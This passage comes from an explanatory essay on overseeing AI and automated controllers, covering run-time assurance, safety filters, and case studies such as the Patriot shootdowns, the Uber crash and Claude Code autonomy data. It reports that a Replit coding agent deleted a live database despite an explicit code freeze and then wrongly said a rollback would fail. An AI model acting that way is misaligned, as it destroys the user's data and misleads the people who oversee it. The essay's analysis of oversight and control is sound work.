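The test lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different conditions. The larger shortfall still matters because the plant's main purpose is to supply heat on demand. In a two-day check, the simulation's energy totals came within 5% to 6% of the real ones.

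The controller's behaviour also looked odd to anyone used to the rules. It never ran the second heat-and-power unit, and it kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. This steadied the temperatures but did not take advantage of price differences between hours in the electricity market. Lademann and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the lack of forecasts among the controller's inputs, the weights in its objective and the low value given to later rewards. They add that operators may be reluctant to accept a controller that behaves so differently from what they know, even if it performs well.

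### Automated insulin dosing

People with diabetes already rely day and night on systems in which a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose and a pump delivers it automatically. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a system whose users don't have to count carbohydrates or announce meals, though they can press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make the dosing stronger or weaker. Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue* that most current products still rely on users to announce meals and exercise.

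A user who announces a meal is supplying data, not approving a dose. If the user eats lunch and enters nothing, the system still calculates and delivers insulin, but with less information.

The largest randomised trial of automated insulin dosing in type 2 diabetes followed 319 people for 13 weeks. According to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, people with automated dosing increased their time in the target glucose range from 48% to 64%. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, ended 0.6 percentage points lower than the comparison group's after adjustment. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated dosing added about 22 percentage points to the time in normal range, or more than five hours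 a day.

Results without a comparison group need more caution. Sequel Med Tech's *Sequel Presents Pivotal Trial of the twiist™ Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) reports that 307 adults, all using the device, lowered their HbA1c by 0.7 points over 13 weeks and raised their time in range from 57% to 73%, with no severe episodes of low blood sugar. In the randomised trial, HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with automated dosing, but the difference from the comparison group was only 0.6 points, so some of Sequel's 0.7-point drop may also have come from taking part in a trial. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the device has since gained clearance for type 2 diabetes.

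Many automated insulin systems calculate doses by predictive control, using a mathematical model of the body, and researchers have begun to replace that calculation with a trained neural network. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot in which a very small network imitated an existing dosing algorithm. In a retrospective check, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the algorithm's, and the doses never differed when glucose was low. Six adults used the network for a week without telling the system about meals, and their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time. Because the test was so small, it shows only that the approach is feasible.

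### Commands from software agents

An AI agent that writes software works in a similar loop. The model reads files, error messages or database query results and outputs a command as text. The program around the model runs the command and feeds the result back as the next input. The effect can be complete within seconds, because no physical equipment such as a chiller has to cool down first. Often no simpler controller sits between the model's output and its execution, so a command that deletes a table is run the same way as one that reads it.

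In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit ran a command that deleted a live database holding records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with the agent. Lemkin wrote in public posts that he had already declared a code freeze and told the agent in writing not to change anything without his permission. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back.

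Lemkin believed that the agent's changes were proposals. But his freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the software around the agent ran commands without waiting for his approval. The test of what happens when the person does nothing would have shown beforehand that the command still runs. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing the code.

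Many reports of the incident repeated the agent's explanation that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. A language model produces such explanations the same way it produces any other text, so they are weak evidence of what caused the command. The agent produced its wrong answer about the rollback in the same way.

### How direct execution goes wrong

Faulty sensor data is the most common cause of problems. In the Trane trials, the researchers found missing values, sensors stuck on one reading, physically impossible readings, and measurements in different units from the limits they were supposed to meet. A person reviewing a proposal might notice that it was based on an impossible temperature, but when outputs are carried out directly, software has to detect such faults. Automatic checks caught many of them but not all.

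A trained model can also adapt to a faulty sensor. At one point in the Trane trials, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main one on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI system learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply to exactly 45 °F. This saved energy, but if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, 47 °F would be too warm until the model had learned from new data. The researchers retrained the model every day, partly because equipment and sensors kept changing.

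Recalibration is one example of a wider problem: conditions in use differ from those in training. The same problem arose when the Darmstadt controller moved from the simulation to the factory. Irpan gives a more extreme example from a game of laser tag, in which pairs of programs learned to play against each other. When researchers paired players from two training runs that differed only in their random starting values, the players did badly because each had learned to deal with one particular opponent. A cooling model trained without data from a heatwave may be just as specialised, and its output will look like any other set-point.

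Other failures come from the objective. In the Darmstadt simulation, the controller earned a better total score than the rules but cut the average run of the heat-and-power units from 15.6 hours to 4.4. Shorter runs mean more starts and more wear. The runs still met the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, and the objective weighted savings elsewhere heavily enough to offset the extra starts. The designers had to put wear and the security of the heat supply on the same scale as money, with no market price for either. The Trane system's objective counted only energy, so the managers had to list everything else they cared about as constraints, and anything they forgot was unprotected.

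Each of these errors does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. A controller on a five-minute cycle makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour night. In a cooled building the rooms warm up slowly, and someone will probably complain before anything breaks. Insulin errors leave less time to react, because a pump can stop delivering but cannot take back a dose. Lemkin had no time to stop the database deletion, and he recovered the data only because a backup existed. In the Trane trials, people discovered some data faults only by watching the system closely or by finding that the fixed rules had already taken control of the plant from it.

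## Automatic limits on direct execution

When no person reviews an AI system's outputs, safeguards against bad ones must be in place before the model produces them. Engineers can restrict which outputs reach the equipment or keep a simpler controller ready to take over. Google's data centres do both, checking each instruction on site and keeping a conventional rule-based controller as a backup.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) groups such methods under the name *run-time assurance*. A run-time assurance mechanism sits between a controller and the equipment, lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones. It uses only the commands and the state of the equipment, so the controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person. Engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again each time they change the controller, which helps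 when they retrain a model often, as in the Trane trials.

### Fixed ranges and rate limits

The simplest limit is a permitted range. Software passes on any output inside the range and replaces any output outside it with the nearest permitted value. Engineers call this replacement clamping. If a cooling plant can't work properly with chilled water above 8 °C, its software might permit settings from 5.5 to 8 °C. If the AI system then output 11 °C by mistake, the chiller would receive a setting of 8 °C.

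A rate limit restricts how fast an output can change. If a temperature set-point can move by at most half a degree every fifteen minutes, a single bad sensor reading can do little harm before the next reading corrects it. The two-hour rule for switching chillers in the Trane trials was a rate limit.

Neither limit accounts for the state of the equipment. Suppose an AI system controls the flow of water into a tank, where the level must not rise above 10 m. Outflow lowers the level by 2 m per hour, and the AI system's output is the rate at which inflow alone would raise it. An output of 4 m per hour therefore raises the level by 2 m per hour. This is harmless when the tank is nearly empty, but if the level is already at 9 m, it reaches the limit in half an hour. A fixed cap of 2 m per hour on the output would prevent this, but then the level could never rise.

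Power grids have the same problem on a larger scale. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that it is straightforward to keep a trained controller's actions within limits. The main difficulty is finding actions that keep the resulting voltages and power flows within their own limits, because the grid responds in complicated ways.

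A system can also be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can't brake in time. A useful limit has to exclude such states as well as the collision.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design pairs a high-performing controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers trust. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way for factories to change their control software without stopping production. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department found a way to improve a product's yield and quality, but the line manager did not want to install it because the last attempt to change the code had shut the process down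 and cost thousands of dollars.

The standard protection at the time was to run several copies of the software and use the output most of them agreed on, which doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

Simplex instead uses two different controllers and a monitor that switches between them. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, each cycle has four steps:

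1. The advanced controller, which may be an AI model, outputs a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the *fallback controller* could still keep the equipment safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller's command goes to the equipment instead.

The monitor only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover after a command is carried out. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that a command that passes this check is safe, while judging whether a complex controller's command is a good one may be impossible. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary one uses control laws from the older Boeing 747. The aircraft should stay within conditions the secondary controller can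 handle while the normal one is flying it.

For the design to work, faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. The simple controller must also run on time and keep working despite every fault the designers have planned for.

The tank's fallback could be to shut the inlet. Suppose the monitor checks every six minutes and the AI system keeps commanding an inflow of 4 m per hour. The level rises by 0.2 m between checks until it reaches 10 m, where the monitor switches to the fallback. Six minutes later the level is down to 9.8 m, the AI system regains control, and the cycle repeats. Hobbs and colleagues note that such rapid switching can wear out valves and other actuators. One remedy is to leave the fallback in control until the equipment meets a separate condition, such as a level below 9 m.

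Engineers traditionally verify the fallback before they install it. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, drop this requirement and rely on checks during operation. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the fallback can keep generating recovery plans while the monitor accepts only those that are safe in simulation. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the equipment follows the last one accepted. Because the monitor checks every plan, even the fallback can be a neural network.

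Run-time assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated plant, for example, the trained controller saved so little energy that the fixed setting alone might be the better choice.

### A rescue in the air

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Here the pilot is the controller that nobody can verify. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

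According to Hobbs and colleagues, preventing collisions ranked third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. This order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

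Researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic recovery would feel unnecessary. The designers therefore did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A cooling plant's limits need similar tuning, because operators who see the fallback take over for no good reason may disable the monitor.

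### Safety filters and the tank

A *safety filter* can adjust a command by a small amount instead of replacing it. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written h(x), where x is the state of the equipment. Engineers choose h so that it is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the tank, h is the remaining height, which is 10 minus the level.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in its safe region exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary, under certain technical conditions. A rule that applies only at the boundary gives a controller no warning, however. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition that applies everywhere in the safe region:

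dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.) Far from the limit, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the limit it can fall only slowly, and at the limit it cannot fall at all.

At each step, the filter then selects the action u that is closest to the AI system's output, u_AI, while satisfying the condition. It does this by minimising (u − u_AI)². If the output already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

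In the tank, the level changes at a rate of u − 2, where u is the inflow, so h changes at a rate of 2 − u. With α at 0.5 per hour, the condition becomes 2 − u ≥ −0.5 × (10 − level), or:

u ≤ 2 + 0.5 × (10 − level)

At a level of 9 m, the highest permitted inflow is 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 m per hour, so the filter cuts an output of 4 to 2.5. The cap depends on the level:

| Level (m) | Highest permitted inflow (m per hour) | What happens to an output of 4 |
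|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | Passes unchanged |
| 6 | 4 | Passes unchanged |
| 8 | 3 | Cut to 3 |
| 9 | 2.5 | Cut to 2.5 |
| 10 | 2 | Cut to 2 |

If the AI system keeps requesting an inflow of 4 from a level of 9 m, the water rises to about 9.4 m after one hour and 9.9 m after four, but never quite reaches 10 m. If a wave or a leak pushes it over the limit, h becomes negative and the condition forces the level back down. At 10.2 m, for example, the cap is 1.9, slightly less than the outflow.

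The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α at 2 per hour, an output of 4 would pass unchanged up to 9 m, and the filter would then have to cut it more sharply. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) brings this kind of adjustment to a type of industrial filter that typically intervenes only at the edge of the safe region. A single parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes.

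The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, runs strangers' code on its robots. Checking every program in advance would take its operators too long, so a filter changes the robots' movements just enough to prevent collisions.

### What the guarantee depends on

The mathematics guarantees safety only for the system the equations describe. Suppose a blockage halves the tank's outflow to 1 m per hour, but the filter still assumes 2. Starting from 9 m, an AI system that keeps requesting an inflow of 4 would overfill the tank in about 49 minutes, even though every command satisfied the filter's condition. Simplex has the same weakness. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how equipment behaves, so that the original design no longer works.

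Engineers can allow for some error in the model. Wabersich and colleagues' guarantee, for instance, holds as long as disturbances stay within assumed bounds. However, this caution can also restrict normal operation. If the tank's filter assumed the worst-case outflow of 1 m per hour, it would withstand the blockage, but under normal conditions the tank would never fill past 8 m.

The measurements have to be right too. If the level gauge reads 1 m too low, the filter will let the real level climb towards 11 m. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery when a system it relies on has failed, because false navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But a gauge that is wrong by a plausible amount would pass such checks. The filter also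 has to keep running. An inflow of 2.5 is safe at 9 m for the moment, but if the connection fails and the valve stays at that setting for three hours, the level reaches 10.5 m.

A limit may also fail to cover the real harm. A limit of 10 m prevents the tank from overflowing, but not from running dry or filling with contaminated water. Each of these harms needs its own limit, which someone has to think of in advance. The building managers in the Trane trials already found this hard.

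Finally, the filter can only work if a safe action exists. If heavy rain adds 3 m per hour to the tank, the level rises by 1 m per hour even with the inlet shut. At 9 m the condition allows a rise of only 0.5 m per hour, so no inflow satisfies it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For one class of systems, they derive tests for finding the region in which the filter always has a permitted action. For states outside that region, Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback controller, which in the tank might open an emergency drain.

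### Limits for software agents

A barrier function needs a measurable state, a model of how actions change it and a boundary between safe and unsafe states. None of these is available in a usable form for an AI agent with access to a company's files and databases. The same command to delete a table may be what the owner asked for or a disaster like the one at Replit. A cap on deleted rows would block legitimate clean-ups and miss an agent that overwrote every customer's address.

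A simple program can check the results of some software tasks. Sha gives the example of sorting a list with a fast program that nobody has verified. The program runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the rest of the system, and it can rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A verified checker then confirms that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program does the sorting, so the result is always correct. Most of an agent's work has no such checker, because what a customer wanted is harder to define than the correct order of a list.

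The other protections in Sha's example still work without a checker. *Permissions* restrict the kinds of action an agent can take. For example, an agent's account might be able to read a database but not write to it. The system that enforces permissions doesn't have to judge whether an action is wise, but an agent with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one.

An *isolated environment* gives the agent a copy of the data and no connection to the live system, so mistakes damage only the copy. Replit separates test databases from live ones in this way. The protection ends when the work leaves the environment, and someone then has to decide whether the work takes effect automatically or waits for approval.

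*Reversible actions* limit the damage from mistakes that get through. Software can move deleted files to a holding area for thirty days, or save a snapshot before each change. A restored backup works much like a fallback controller, and the Simplex conditions apply here too. If an agent can delete the backups as well as the data, there is no working fallback. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time, and it can't recall confidential data that the agent has already sent out.

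### Checking the assumptions behind a decision

The filters and monitors described so far test a command against the state of the equipment. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes also checking the assumptions behind the decision. The paper covers telephone and data networks, where several AI controllers may share equipment and one can undo the conditions that another relied on.

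Under this proposal, the system would record each decision with its assumptions, such as the available capacity, the validity of the input data and the policies in force. It would check these assumptions before carrying out the decision and keep monitoring them afterwards. If an assumption did not hold, the system could modify, delay, reject or roll back the action. For example, a set-point of 7 °C in a cooling plant might assume that two chillers are running. If one chiller broke down ten minutes later, the system would flag the set-point even though 7 °C was still within the permitted range.

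Identifying the assumptions behind a neural network's decision is the hard part, because engineers can't read them directly from the model. Belter and Głąbowski suggest inferring them from external constraints, the data available at the time, explanation methods and the model's past behaviour. They acknowledge that the resulting list may be incomplete. Any check must also fit within the controller's cycle, which lasts between 10 milliseconds and one second for some of the network controllers they discuss. They leave open how a system would recognise, at the moment of decision, which actions it could reverse. The proposal has an initial architecture and a formal model, but no experiments yet.

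Another approach is to test an action first on a *digital twin*, a simulation kept up to date with data from the real system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) recommends this for data centres and the networks that connect them. Belter and Głąbowski object that predicting an action's probable effects doesn't settle whether the AI system should be allowed to take it. A twin also shares the main weakness of the tank's filter, because a harmful action can pass the test if the simulation is inaccurate.

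### Human oversight exercised in advance

People choose the 10 m limit, the value of α and the conditions for switching to the fallback, and so exercise a form of human oversight before the AI system produces any output. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the term "human-in-command" for an arrangement in which people define the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI system operates only within them. It also notes that oversight measures under the EU's AI Act can include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Baum and Laux would count choices such as the 10 m limit as anticipatory involvement only if people can still revise them while the system is in use.

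Automatic limits are the only form of oversight fast enough for some actions. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds to keep a failure from spreading. People who set limits in advance also have time to think, whereas in a crisis, stress narrows their attention and they make more mistakes.

But people who set limits in advance don't see the individual case. If the right inflow for the tank is 0.5 and the AI system outputs 2.4, the filter lets it through because 2.4 is safe. The limits prevent harms that someone foresaw, but they don't make the system's decisions good. They can also go out of date when the equipment or its surroundings change.

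Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the worst failures in critical infrastructure often come from events that nobody modelled, or from small faults that spread from one system to another. They nevertheless recommend the human-in-command arrangement for crises, where people may have to make political and ethical choices. This arrangement depends heavily on escalation thresholds to bring in a person when events go beyond the plan, and a threshold works only if the surprise affects something that the system measures. A tank controller with a level gauge could call an engineer if a blocked outflow made the water rise faster than predicted, but without a water quality sensor it would keep filling the tank even if the water were contaminated.

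## Actions that go ahead unless a person stops them

Limits set in advance don't cover problems nobody foresaw, such as the contaminated water in the tank. One remedy is to have a person watch the system and step in when something looks wrong. The output still takes effect unless the person stops it, so the person is a switch rather than a gate under Baum and Laux's test.

A veto window, like the fifteen-minute countdown on the building engineer's screen, gives the person time to stop an action before it starts. Without one, the action starts at once and the person can only interrupt or reverse it. In both cases, the system treats a lack of response as approval. If the engineer falls asleep, the system's log may look the same as on a night when the engineer read every notice and agreed.

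### The timing condition

A watcher can prevent harm only if four steps fit into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Both times are measured from the moment of the error. The time to act includes the equipment's response time, because a chiller takes a while to produce colder water after someone enters a new setting.

Suppose the AI system in a cooling plant sets the water to 11 °C instead of 7 °C on a warm afternoon, and the rooms would become uncomfortable after 60 minutes if nobody intervened. An alarm sounds after 10 minutes, when the water passes 8 °C. The engineer takes 10 minutes to rule out a broken chiller or a faulty sensor and 2 minutes to decide what to do. Switching to the fixed rules and cooling the water again takes another 18 minutes. The problem is fixed after 40 minutes, 20 minutes before the rooms would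 become uncomfortable. These durations are assumed, and a real plant's would depend on its size and the weather.

Without the alarm, the engineer can find the error only by checking the screen once an hour. The last three steps still take 30 minutes, so the engineer is in time only if the next check comes within 30 minutes of the error, which happens about half the time. The engineer also has to switch off the AI control. Otherwise, a system that chooses settings every five minutes, as in the Trane trials, could soon replace a hand-typed 7 °C with another 11 °C.

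A driver supervising an automated car may have only seconds to intervene. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a test vehicle travelling at 44 mph would have needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. It would have covered roughly 70 feet in that time. If a pedestrian comes into view 250 feet ahead, the driver has the other 180 feet, or a little under three seconds, to notice, understand, decide and reach the brake. A driver who looks at a phone for those three seconds would brake too late to stop before reaching the pedestrian.

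A late intervention can still reduce the harm. An engineer who arrives after 90 minutes ends the discomfort, and a driver who brakes late hits the pedestrian at a lower speed.

A veto window delays an action to give a person a better chance of stopping it. Nobody can read and stop a database command that finishes in a second. If Replit's software had held the deletion for an hour and notified Lemkin, he could have stopped it, provided he saw the message.

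### Bainbridge's ironies

The timing condition assumes an alert and competent watcher, but long periods of watching make people less alert and less competent. The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them. They automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

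Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and current knowledge of the plant's state. Bainbridge observed that control-room operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

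The operator cannot easily check the computer's decisions. If engineers chose the computer because it weighs more factors and works faster than a person, the operator can only judge whether its results look acceptable.

The main irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that later supervisors of automated plants would lack the experience the first ones had gained by running the plants manually.

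A watcher who has lost awareness of the situation takes longer to notice and understand a problem, and one who has lost skill takes longer to decide and act, so either may be too late to stop the action. Later research supports the concern about attention. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rare.

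### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and fires interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament, the Patriot battery misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars. A fault in the aircraft's identification system contributed. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

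The Patriot crew took part in the decision to fire on the Tornado. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in accordance with existing procedures. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and wrote that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. These accounts don't establish whether the battery would have fired if the crew had done nothing, so the crew may have had to approve the shot or may only have been able to stop it. Either way, they were the last people who could catch a wrong classification.

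The board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its "missile" labels would have been wrong. Crews would have had good reason to doubt the label, but they had been trained to trust it.

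Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified some targets, but the operators' training never covered this. As engineers automated more functions, crews gradually went from operating the system to supervising it. Their training still consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

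Officers in the crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing attributed this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. The case therefore supports only part of Bainbridge's argument, because the officers lacked practice but automation was not the only reason.

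The board recommended more operator involvement and control. This might slow decisions enough to let a missile through, whereas Patriot had engaged every ballistic missile that threatened its assigned areas, with eight successes and one probable success. More control also achieves little if operators accept whatever the system recommends. Hawley also quotes the board's recommendation that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises they haven't been briefed on.

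### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV that Uber was testing was driving itself when it struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's procedures required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, with hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and cameras.

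| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The SUV leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now see the pedestrian, about 243 feet ahead |
| 2.6 | The software classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle, still outside the SUV's path |
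| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in the SUV's path and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The SUV hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

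The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified an object, it also discarded the record of where the object had been, so the software could not detect that the pedestrian was crossing the road.

The engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that didn't exist, and they relied on the operator in a real emergency. But the vehicle gave no signal when the delay began, and the alert left only 0.2 seconds to react, so the operator could realistically prevent the crash only by spotting the pedestrian unaided. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond, while this operator had about one second.

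Phone records showed that the operator had been streaming a video throughout the trip. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. It also found that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one.

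Uber's software also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors and no reaction from the driver. Its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so these results need some caution, but an independent track test also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. When harm is seconds away, an automatic brake is a better safeguard than a person who has been watching for hours.

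Uber later restored the second operator, kept Volvo's systems switched on and removed the delay. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

When the NTSB published its findings in 2019, every production vehicle on US public roads still needed a driver to monitor it or be ready to take over. Driverless taxis now carry passengers. In those that Waymo runs in several US cities, software does all the ordinary driving, including emergency braking. Remote staff help when a situation is ambiguous to the software, such as a lane blocked by roadworks. The car sends them a question with its camera views, and a staff member answers it or suggests a path. The software does not have to follow this advice.

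This arrangement divides the work according to how much time there is to respond. A remote worker would have to receive the video, understand the scene and send a reply, which takes too long to prevent a collision. A car that has stopped at a roadblock can usually wait, and the main effect is to delay the passengers and the traffic behind.

During ordinary driving, the car doesn't depend on a remote worker watching it. At the roadworks, the worker advises the car. The car can reject that advice, which protects people nearby if the worker has missed something, such as a cyclist just outside the camera's view. A company that cites its remote staff as proof of human control should therefore say which of their instructions the car must obey.

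### Watching software agents

Users of coding agents can often choose whether to approve each action or let the agent act while they watch. Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks for approval by default, but users can turn on automatic approval and interrupt when they want to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer users with experienced ones.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
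|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newer users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often.

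There are other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approval. Experienced users may also be different kinds of people from newcomers. The data on automatic approval covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the February 2026 post had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from early on.

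Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a dangerous action. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The post gives no separate rate for refused approvals, so it is unclear how many bad actions newer users prevented that way.

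The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Whether that is too many depends on how many of those turns contained a mistake. If 9% of turns went seriously wrong, an interruption rate of 9% could mean that users caught every failure or that they missed them all. The figures show that experienced users check less in advance and intervene more afterwards, but not whether their interventions more often caught real mistakes. Measuring that would require the share of mistakes that users catch, for example from a trial with deliberately planted errors.

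The number of interventions can also change because the agent gets better or worse. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the staff may have needed to step in less often.

People watching an agent write code also have more time to catch mistakes than they would in many other jobs. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but people can usually test and review code before they release it, so a mistake may do no harm for hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift to watching may be slower or look different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. In a separate sample of actions by customers' agents, about 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so interrupting the agent afterward would be too late.

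The agent can also stop itself. Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It then waits for the person's answer before continuing, but it pauses only when it recognises that it should ask. Anthropic, which sells the product, argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively.

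### What effective monitoring needs

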